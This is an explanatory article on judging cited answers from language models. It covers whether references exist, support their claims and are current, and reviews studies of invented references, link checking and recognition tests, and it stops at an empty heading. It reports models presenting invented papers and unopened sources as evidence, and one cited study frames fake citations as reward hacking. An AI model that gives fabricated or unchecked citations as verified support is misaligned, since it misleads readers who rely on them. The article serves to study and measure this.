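# Invented Sources, False Conclusions and Unreliable Information: Telling Them Apart When Language Models Are Evaluated

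## The separate questions to ask of a cited answer

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from patterns in its training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to answer factual questions, do legal research and write parts of scientific papers. Many of the answers include references, such as a paper with its authors and year, the name of a court case or a link to a web page. A reference lets the reader check the answer, but it also makes the answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

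A cited answer can mislead in several ways. The source may not exist, or it may be about something else. It may be a guideline that its publisher has since replaced, or a page that no careful person would rely on. The answer may also be false, whatever its source. People often call all of these problems hallucination, but researchers disagree about what the word means. Here it means only a statement that a model presents as fact without a basis in its training or in the material it was given. Some of these errors do get published. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers, that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references.

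### References from memory

A model works closed-book when it answers from memory, without search or supplied documents. If a user asks such a model for a paper on some topic, it is likely to produce a surname, then an initial, a year in brackets, a title that shares words with the topic, a journal from the right field and a range of pages, because its training text contained a great many reference lists. It has no catalogue in which to look up these details as it generates them. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that current models hold no mapping from a stretch of generated text back to the documents that supported it.

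Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis (a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy), the model cited a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page numbers. Niimi matched two of the surnames to one real study, the start of the title to another and the journal name to a third. The rest of the title and the numbers were fictitious. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) observes that each field of such a reference can look correct on its own even though the combination matches no publication.

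Models produce correct references by the same process. The details of a famous paper appear so often in the training text, in reference lists, blogs and discussions, that the most likely continuation is the true one, and the model reproduces the record almost word for word. The details of an obscure paper appear much less often, so the model fills the gaps with plausible ones. The reader can't tell from the format of the reference which of these happened. A model can also decline to give a reference or reply that it cannot verify one. Graders have to count these abstentions separately from right and wrong answers.

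### References from a search

A search-augmented model retrieves web pages or documents before or while it answers. The model first writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of results, typically with an address, a title and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. The model may then open some of the pages, or it may write the answer and attach links without opening any. In its developer documentation, OpenAI lists three actions that its search tool can record (running a search, opening a page, finding text within a page) and notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites.

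A model with a search tool may not use it for every question. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information, such as prices or news, and answers directly when the question draws on established facts. The same product can therefore answer one question from the web and the next without searching. A model that does search can still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that made up web addresses although they had real search results to draw on.

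A reader who sees a link will probably assume that the model opened the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, print the trace of a case where it did not. They told a commercial model that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own site, and received 18 results. It opened none of them and confirmed the statement with a citation to that site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Even if a model fetches the page, its answer may be out of date. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes answers from OpenAI's service that quoted the old version of a page just after the service had fetched the new one. The tool probably answered from a stored copy, and the fetch only updated that copy for the next question.

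### Four questions

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows citations from the user's query through the source to the answer and points out that each step can fail independently. Separating the answer into four parts helps to find the step that failed. The claim is a statement the model attaches a reference to. The reference is the pointer to a source, such as a title, authors' names, a case name or a web address. The source is the document the reference points to, if there is one. The conclusion is the final answer to the user's question. In a one-line answer, the claim and the conclusion may be the same sentence, but a longer answer usually builds its conclusion from several claims and some reasoning that no reference covers.

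Four yes-or-no questions then apply:

- **E** (existence): does the reference identify a real document?
- **S** (support): does the document support the claim?
- **R** (reliability): is the document current and trustworthy?
- **T** (truth): is the conclusion true at the date of the question?

E concerns only the reference, and a checker can often answer it by searching a library catalogue or court database. The answer is still yes if the year is wrong or a co-author is missing, as long as the reference leads to one particular document. Niimi gives such references a middle score, between correct and wholly invented. To answer S, the checker has to read the document and compare it with the claim.

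A document gets a yes on R only if it is both current and trustworthy. It is current if its content still holds and nobody has replaced, overruled or retracted it. It is trustworthy if its kind, origin and standing justify relying on it for the question at hand. Seo and colleagues note that the same personal blog may do for a cooking question and be the wrong place to look for medical advice. Graders therefore need to know what the user asked before they can grade R. However, a grader who knows the right answer can settle T without seeing any of the references.

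S presupposes E. A document can support a claim only through its contents, and a document that does not exist has none. In symbols, S ⇒ E, and therefore not-E ⇒ not-S. R presupposes E for the same reason. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, a test of Chinese legal research reports, build this order into their grading: they first try to find the cited law or case, then compare the report's description with the text, then ask whether the text supports the point at issue. One report in their study cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that their checks could not match to any valid legal document, so there was no text to compare. (Their line between the questions runs a little differently. They take marks off for an expired statute under existence, where the scheme here would put it under R.)

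If the four questions were independent, their yes-or-no answers could combine in sixteen ways. Only ten combinations are possible because some of the questions depend on E. There are eight for a document that exists and two for one that doesn't, since only T then remains open.

T depends on none of the others. A model may reproduce a correct figure that appeared on hundreds of training pages, then generate a reference for it that matches nothing. E, S and R all fail in that case, but the conclusion is still true. T can also fail when E, S and R all hold, because a model can reason badly from good documents and a respectable document can contain a mistake. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make the second point in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, observing that a wrong answer may include a correct citation to a document that contains false information.

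All four questions are about the answer as the reader sees it. A further question is whether the model used the cited document to reach the answer, which is called causal reliance. Readers cannot tell this from the finished text. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says the same. The answer looks identical whether the model took it from the document or produced it from memory and added the citation afterwards.

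### One question about a dose, five answers

In this fictitious example, a drug called tolumerin lowers blood pressure. On 1 October 2026, a user asks for the highest daily dose for an adult with moderately reduced kidney function. The current guideline, from 2025, sets the normal maximum at 60 mg a day and limits these patients to one third of that, so the right answer is 20 mg. The 2019 guideline, which the 2025 one replaced, allowed them 40 mg.

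| Version | Answer and reference | E | S | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | The normal maximum is 60 mg and the limit here is one third of it (2025 guideline), so 20 mg. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented reference | 20 mg, with a reference to a 2023 journal article that nobody ever wrote. | no | – | – | yes |
| Real paper on another point | 20 mg, with a reference to a sound 2024 trial that compared 10 mg with a placebo in patients with reduced kidney function and gave no maximum. | yes | no | yes | yes |
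| Replaced guideline | 40 mg, with a reference to the 2019 guideline. | yes | yes | no | no |
| Faulty reasoning | The normal maximum is 60 mg and the limit here is one third of it (2025 guideline), so 60 − 20 = 40 mg. | yes | yes | yes | no |

A dash means that there is no document to which the question could apply.

Three of the five answers give the right dose, and all three would get full marks on a test that compares only the final number with an answer key. Only the sound answer would give a pharmacist evidence for the dose. The last two answers give the same wrong dose, and both would pass a check that each document exists and supports its claim. The first of these repeats an error in the 2019 guideline, while the second cites a correct document but the model subtracted a third when it should have calculated a third.

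An outdated source can still lead to a true conclusion. If the 2025 guideline had kept the old limit of 40 mg, the fourth answer would have been true, but R would still be no. The PayPal reply relied on an outdated article, and its conclusion was false, as in the table.

The marks for faulty reasoning also depend on where the reference is placed. In the table it follows the two statements about the limit, which the guideline does support. If the model had put it after "40 mg", the cited claim would be the 40 mg figure, which the guideline does not support, and S would change to no. A grader therefore has to decide which words a reference covers before answering S. This is often awkward because models tend to attach citations to fragments. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the cited statement is the single word "tallest", and the grader has to reconstruct a claim about emperor penguins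 from it.

### Different causes and different remedies

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that ungrounded statements, retrieval errors, stale data and faulty reasoning involve different capabilities of a model, so tests should evaluate them separately. The dose example also shows a practical reason to separate them, since fixing one bad answer there does little to fix another.

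The model invented the article by generating a record from memory. Looking up every reference in a catalogue would catch this, and so would a rule that the model may cite only documents its search returned. Neither measure would catch the problem with the 2024 trial, which is in the catalogue and could easily have come up in the search. The trial is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim the model cited it for, and finding that error requires comparing the passage with the claim.

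That comparison does not catch the outdated 2019 guideline, because the guideline does contain the figure of 40 mg. Catching it requires knowing from another source that a newer edition exists, and preventing it requires changing how the system selects its sources. A better search would not help with the last answer. The model already had the right guideline and described it correctly, so the subtraction needs checking.

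## Whether the cited source exists

A reference has source validity if it identifies a real document and describes it correctly. This is stricter than question E, where the reference only has to lead to one particular document. The invented article in the dose example is easy to catch, but many real cases are less clear. Studies draw the line between careless and invented references in different places, which is partly why their results differ.

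### Kinds of invalid reference

In the worst case, the cited work does not exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues found no such article in any major database.

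More of the record may be genuine. The RFM reference had real surnames and a real journal name, but no article has its title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises an early study of ChatGPT by Walters and Wilder, in which the fabricated references always combined a real journal name with a nonexistent article title.

Some references describe a real work inaccurately. A 2021 conference paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane, and Xu and colleagues at first found nothing under that title. The citation had the correct authors and conference, but the paper's actual title is "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", followed by a long subtitle. A determined reader could still find the paper, so the answer to E is yes.

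A citation's identifier can also belong to a different work. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page, and papers on the public archive arXiv have an arXiv number. In one test, Google's Gemini returned the titles the user had asked about, but with arXiv numbers that opened other papers. Someone who checked only the link or only the title would have found a real paper and could have missed the mismatch.

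A web address may also fail because the page is no longer there. An older study found that more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the content originally cited. Those pages were real, and an archive may still hold copies.

Ansari sorted 100 fabricated references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025 by their main fault, according to the same summary of earlier work in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Sixty-six were total fabrications, 27 had some false details, 4 used the identifier of another work, and the other 3 were placeholders or had a title that only sounded right. Because the sample included only references already judged to be fabricated, these proportions don't show how often a model cites a real paper with the wrong year.

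### Looking a reference up

Checking thousands of references requires software, and most studies use the same basic procedure. The software splits each reference into its parts, searches several databases and scores how closely the results match the reference. A person then looks at the doubtful cases.

Xu and colleagues' program first extracts the title, authors, year and venue from a reference. It searches its own earlier results, then DBLP (a catalogue of computer science papers) and Google Scholar, and then the general web. If all of these fail, a language model rereads the original reference in case the first step split it wrongly, and the search starts over. The program compares only titles. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and converts the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. It accepts a reference as valid if the best match scores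 above 0.9, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses more of the record. Its score is

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the venues, each between 0 and 1. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 is "existing". Below 0.60 it is "fabricated", and anything in between is "unresolved".

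The two methods can disagree about the same reference. Suppose a model gives a real paper's title, year and venue but the wrong authors. Xu and colleagues' program accepts the reference because the titles match exactly, but the formula gives 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, which is unresolved. If the model instead gives a real paper's authors, year and venue but makes up a title that is only half similar to the real one, the program rejects the reference. The formula gives 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, which is also unresolved, although the cited work does not exist.

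| Fault | Title search | Score from several fields | Opening the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | no match | low | an error or an unrelated work |
| Real authors, invented title | no match | often in the middle | an error or an unrelated work |
| Real title, wrong authors | match | often in the middle | usually the right work |
| Real work, badly garbled title | no match | often in the middle | usually the right work |
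| Right title, another work's identifier | match | high if the other fields are right | another work |

### Why "not found" does not prove "invented"

No database lists every publication, so a search can miss a report, a recent preprint or a paper in a small journal. It can also miss a well-known paper if the software extracted the title incorrectly.

Xu and colleagues ran their program on about 2.2 million references in published conference papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent roughly a month checking these by hand. They found that 1,301 were valid references to real academic works and another 490 pointed to websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 were real works with wrong details, and nobody could trace the other 603, which made up 24% of the flagged references.

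The same program did much better on references that models had generated. Researchers checked 400 of those it had marked invalid, and 392 were. The main reason is that invalid references are far more common in model output than in published papers. About half of the models' references were invalid, so the program's mistakes made up a small share of its flags. Almost every reference in a published paper is real, so even a very low error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A failed search is therefore strong evidence of invention when a model has just produced the reference from memory, but much weaker evidence when the reference comes from a published bibliography.

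Even an untraceable reference may have an innocent explanation. One of the 603 is to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. Several papers by the same research group cite it, but the journal has no such article. Xu and colleagues suspect that it is an internal or restricted document. Another of the references appears in a 2022 security paper published before the release of ChatGPT. It is to a talk at a 2021 conference, but Xu and colleagues searched the complete proceedings and did not find it.

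*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* uses an "unresolved" label because of this uncertainty. A study with only two labels has to call a reference with a score of 0.75 either "real" or "invented", and either choice will often be wrong. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained unresolved. The label covered between 36% and 61% of the references, depending on the model and the prompt, so the way a study treats it can change the result substantially. Dividing the unresolved references in the proportions found by the hand check gives fabrication rates between 33% and 75%, compared with 16% to 55% under the original labels.

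### When labelling errors make the rate too high

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and checked 69,557 references against three databases. Each reference was scored from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a database record, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. A reference with at least 80 points is "confirmed", one with 65 to 79 is "probable", and the rest are "hallucinated". The headline hallucination rates, which include the "probable" references, range from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

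A reference to a real paper can easily end up in the middle band. The title score is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model gives only the first five words of a ten-word title, with the right authors and year, the reference scores 30 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, a total of 70.

To test the labels, Naser took 75 references from each band and used another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, to check whether they were real. It classified as real all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 hallucinated ones. Because of those 8, Naser concludes that the reported rates are conservative estimates of true hallucination. That is backwards if "conservative" means that the true rate is probably higher, because real references labelled as hallucinated make the measured rate too high.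 Invented references among the confirmed ones would make it too low, but the check found none. In the limitations section, Naser calls the same rates "conservative upper bounds", which fits the evidence better.

About 42% of all the references scored below 80, but applying the judge's verdicts to each band suggests that about 17% were invented. This estimate, which is calculated from Naser's counts and does not appear in the paper, treats every reference that the judge did not call real as invented. It is approximate because the verdicts come from a language model and the samples are small. Most of the difference comes from the probable band, where nearly every reference in the sample was real.

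The threshold also affects the models' ranking. If the probable references count as real, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second.

Another feature of the design probably lowers the rates. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for foundational work. The average of two groups cannot be lower than both of them, so the overall 42% must include other references. These probably come from a third condition, in which the models chose five papers from a list in the prompt and could copy the titles, which is much easier than remembering them. The headline rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often these models invent references from memory.

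### Tests that ask models for references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they extracted from the replies, 50.3% were invalid. The rate was 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.92% for GPT-5, 59.47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The models were released between December 2024 and September 2025, so they belong to an earlier generation than those now in use.

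The prompt required each model to provide exactly the number of references requested and ruled out an empty list. A model that could produce only four suitable papers when asked for ten had to make up the other six or break the instructions. The rates therefore show how often models invent references when they cannot abstain, and a user who accepts a shorter list might see fewer inventions. But asking for 30 references instead of 10 had no consistent effect, so list length does not seem to be the main cause. The program compares only titles, so the rates also leave out every reference with a correct title and wrong authors.

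Switching on web search did not help much either. The average invalid rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose by 16 percentage points. However, Xu and colleagues reached the models through an intermediary service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about how models perform when they do search.

The test in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* is closer to how people write. Four models without search answered 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a certain claim, each time writing a short academic paragraph with five or eight references. The researchers repeated this under five sets of instructions and collected 17,443 references. Claude Sonnet had the best result when the prompt asked for a survey of related work, but only 47.5% of those references were labeled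 "existing". With the basic prompt, the share was 38.1% for Claude Sonnet, 23.5% for GPT-4o and less than 10% for the two smaller open models.

When the prompt restricted the references to recent years, the share fell sharply, to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o. At most 2.6% of the models' references had a year outside the range, but the models gave acceptable years to papers that the databases could not confirm. Checking the dates alone would therefore have missed the problem.

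In all three studies of references from memory, models do worse on recent work. Among the references Xu and colleagues collected, 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. This is probably because recent papers, like obscure ones, are rare in the training text. Part of the effect may come from the checking, since databases take time to list new papers. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by also searching the general web, and they still find that the share of invalid references rises steeply for recent years.

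Results for similar models differ widely between studies. About 78% of Claude Sonnet 4's references passed in the first test, while a Sonnet model reached 38% with the basic prompt in the second. These results could both be right, because the tests differed. In the first, models had to list papers from a whole field of computer science that were related to a representative paper named in the prompt, and any close match on title passed. In the second, they had to cite evidence on particular questions, from medicine to the humanities, and most of the record had to match.

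It is harder to learn whether a model would invent references if nobody asked for any. In one condition, Naser did not request references and told the models not to cite any papers. Naser found no formal citations in the 3,030 replies and concluded that requesting references causes models to invent them. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction, not whether they would have invented references without it.

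### When the model has the title and a search tool

A model with a search tool should find a paper easily when given the title. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PaperAsk*, using the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. They gave the models the exact titles of computer science papers on arXiv and asked for each paper's bibliographic record. They had first confirmed that a normal web search for each title returned the right paper as the top result.

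| Papers per query | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 48% |

The table gives the share of queries that failed. A query failed if a single record was wrong or missing, so some increase was inevitable. If Gemini had made mistakes on individual records at the same rate throughout, a 3% failure rate for three papers would correspond to about 10% for ten papers. The same calculation gives about 7% for GPT-4o and 27% for GPT-5. The actual rates are much higher, so the models did get worse at each record as the list grew. For Gemini, a 48% failure rate over ten papers corresponds to an error in only about 6% of individual records. (These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume that mistakes on different records are independent.)

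A query can also fail without the model inventing anything. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 often refused or returned an incomplete list, while Gemini always returned the full number of records. In queries for ten papers, 35% of Gemini's replies contained false arXiv numbers that led to other papers. Gemini has the lowest failure rate in the last row, but a user would notice GPT-5's missing records and could easily overlook Gemini's false ones. A score that separated missing records from false ones could well rank the two models differently.

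### Dead links and invented addresses

Search-augmented models usually cite web addresses, which a program can test by requesting the page. If the server returns an error, the page may have been removed since the search engine indexed it, or it may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tries to tell these cases apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It counts an address that doesn't open as stale if the archive has a copy, and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

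The researchers checked about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses did not open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no archived copy. For OpenAI's agent the two figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its bad links led to pages that had once existed. For Google's agent they were 18.5% and 13.3%, so most of its bad links were probably invented. A fresher search index would help reduce links to pages that no longer exist, but would do little to reduce invented links.

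Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, meaning that every address that failed was also missing from the archive. This suggests that the models generated these addresses rather than taking them from search results, but the evidence is weak because each model had only about 18 to 35 failed addresses.

The paper describes its hallucination rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful for the same reason as in Naser's study. If a real page has gone offline and the archive never visited it, the method counts its address as hallucinated, which makes the rate too high. Other errors make the rate too low. For example, an invented address can open a site's home page and pass as a working link. It is unclear which kind of error is larger, so the rates are better treated as estimates.

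A working page can also return an error message. Academic publishers often block automated requests, and in a second part of the study such blocks affected between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses. The researchers rightly did not count these addresses as failures. When they opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to live sites.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When models could call a link checker and correct their answers, the share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of blocked requests and similar obstacles. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, also called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. This kind of check also cannot detect a working link that leads to the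 wrong page.

### Invented references in published papers

Some bad references get through peer review. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the 56,381 they examined from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers affected was between 0.76% and 0.98% in each year from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Reviewers are unlikely to catch these references, since 77% of the 30 reviewers in the team's survey said they did not check references thoroughly.

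The earlier years show that people produce invalid references without help from AI. Sixteen papers cite a study called "AugMix" under the same wrong title, and Xu and colleagues traced the probable source to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The increase in 2025 fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers say their data cannot establish the cause. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that Sakai and colleagues found a steeper rise in computational linguistics. In their audit of 17,842 papers, the share with at least one hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

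Totals for the wider literature are much further apart. The audit of PubMed Central mentioned at the start flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. Another audit, of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. It covered PubMed Central and three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where authors can post papers before peer review. The first number also counts only individual references that looked suspicious enough to flag, whereas the second is an estimate of the total.

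The rate of suspect references a report gives can depend heavily on what it counts, even within one set of papers. In Xu and colleagues' data, the program flagged about one reference in 870, while about one in 3,000 proved invalid and about one in 3,600 was untraceable.

Larger audits can't check every reference by hand. Sixteen people needed a month to check 2,530 references, so the same team would need nearly five years for 146,932. Software has to do most of the checking, and it produces false alarms. In Xu and colleagues' audit, about 1,800 flagged references turned out to be real works or ordinary websites, roughly one in 1,200 of all the references examined. At that rate, 111 million references would produce about 90,000 false alarms. An audit of that size has to correct for them, for instance by subtracting the rate of untraceable references in papers published before ChatGPT's release.

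## Whether a model can tell a real reference from an invented one

Checking references against databases is slow and raises false alarms, so it would help if a language model could judge from the reference alone whether it is real. Models invent many references themselves, but they may still be able to recognise invented ones, because that is a different task from avoiding them.

### Writing a reference and judging one

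A model that writes a reference from memory produces it piece by piece, so it can avoid inventing one only by stopping partway or declining at the start. Judging whether a given reference is real is easier in some respects, because the model receives the complete record, it can assess whether the authors, title and journal belong together, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

How often a model cites also depends on things that have little to do with its knowledge of the literature. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, cited far less often than versions that had received further training. Answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt signalled that citations were expected, compared with 0.97 for a prompt matched for length. A model that could recognise a bad reference may therefore still write one because the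 prompt calls for citations.

A model that declines every request for references never invents any, but it may be unable to tell which references in a list are fake.

### Asking a model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models can recognise references they have invented. They asked each of six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

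The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without search. They asked directly whether the paper existed, using three wordings ten times each, and counted how often the model said yes. They also asked indirectly, by having the model say who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and then estimate how far the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from advice to detectives to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions, because two people can easily agree on a "yes" but are less likely to make up the same details.

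Agrawal and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles but often correctly recalled who wrote real papers. For example, a model confirmed that an invented paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked for its authors, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model has enough information to recognise its inventions, the fault may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it has learned. Changing the generation process could then reduce the problem without new training.

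This argument is plausible, but consistent answers show only that the model associates a title with certain names. If the title is a garbled version of a real one, like the Kenny and Keane title in the last section, the model may well name the right authors every time, and the faulty reference would then pass. A real but obscure paper could fail the test because the model has seen too little about it to name the same authors twice. So the method may partly separate familiar titles from unfamiliar ones.

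Later tests mostly give models references they did not write themselves. Many also let models search and use more than two labels. For example, *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) sorts references into valid, partially valid and hallucinated.

### Building a recognition test

A recognition test needs real and invented references in the same style. If only the real ones had DOIs, or if the invented ones came from another field, a model could separate them without recognising any paper. A good test also includes real references with one or two details changed, since many faulty references in practice have errors like these.

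Sensitivity is the share of fakes that a model flags, specificity is the share of real references that it accepts, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 fakes and 20 of 100 real references. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 80% and its precision is 90/110, or 82%.

A test without real references can measure only sensitivity, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports such a test, in which a tool checked the 100 fabricated references that Ansari had sorted by hand. The tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial, close to Ansari's split.

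Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a test with three grades of severity from 982 real physics references in 42 single-topic groups. They left 356 unchanged ("exact"). For another 300, they had GPT-4o-mini change details such as an author's name, the year or the DOI, while keeping the title mostly intact ("minor"). The same model rewrote the remaining 326 as plausible papers that do not exist ("major"). Each topic has a similar mix of all three grades, so a reference's topic does not indicate its grade.

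They set aside 190 references for tuning and tested on the other 792. The table gives each grade's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number and reaches 100 only when both are perfect.

| System | Web search | Exact | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | no | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | yes | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 |
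| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 55.6 | 45.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 75.0 | 70.1 | 90.0 |
| CITECHECK | yes | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 |

Every system was best at detecting wholly invented papers and worst at detecting altered references. A wrong year or a changed initial looks much like ordinary variation between citation styles. A test that scored only the "major" column would considerably overstate how well these systems find faulty references in general.

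Search improved every score, but it also changed the task, because the model could compare a reference with a record instead of relying on what it learned in training. CITECHECK first searches several databases for the closest match, and then a model rates how well the reference agrees with that match from 0 to 10. A rating of at least 7.25 means "exact" and a rating below 1.25 means "major". High scores suggest that such a system is useful for checking references, but they don't show that the model could recognise a fake without search. Khajavi and colleagues also point out that their test covers one field and that a single model generated all the fakes. They chose the two cut-offs on references from the same set, so the system may do less well on faults that people or other models produce.

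### Easy fakes

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, without search, on both producing and recognising legal citations, using questions drawn from 1,000 US court decisions. In one task, a model read a lawyer's question based on a decision and had to list the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. In another, it read a paragraph with a single citation and had to say whether the volume, page or series was wrong, and scores ran from 41 to 76. In a third, it had to say whether a named case was the right authority for a legal point, and scores ran from 67 to 96. Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier for models than generation.

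The scoring exaggerates this gap. A model that names only wrong cases in the listing task gets nothing, while a wrong verdict in the checking tasks still earns 1 or 2 points out of 5. If these points convert directly to a scale of 100, a program that claimed an error every time and never supplied the right correction would score 40. One that approved every citation would score 60, assuming that half of the citations are correct. These calculations are not in the paper. On the task with altered volumes and pages, 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, and only SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored above 60. The other 20 did worse than a program that approves everything would, so this task offers little evidence that models can spot a wrong citation from memory.

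The scores for judging named cases are higher, but the wrong citations are easy to spot. Chen and colleagues made them by replacing the right case with a random one. In one example, they state that the Utah Supreme Court stressed the time limits in probate law in a case about the estate of Gordon Warren Womack, then ask whether a lawyer can cite *Clayton v. University of Kansas Hospital Authority* for that point. A model needs no knowledge of either decision to reject the Kansas case, and it can copy the correct case from the question. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored highest on this task with 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. Knowledge of case law can hardly explain that order. The substituted cases are also real, so the task does not test whether a model can recognise an invented one.

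Models find closer substitutes much harder to reject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that when a cited authority dealt with the right legal topic but made a different point, leading models accepted it 40–63% of the time. The two tests used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much a random swap can raise a score. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) takes its types of error from real court filings, which should make its fakes more like those a judge would see.

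Chen and colleagues also told three models not to guess when unsure of a citation. Llama-3.1-8B, which had never declined before, then declined in 37.3% of its answers, and Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 10.2% to 30.1%. Mistral-7B declined in only 1.7%, despite its high score for checking cases. None of the three got better at naming the right cases.

### Tidy records and untidy manuscripts

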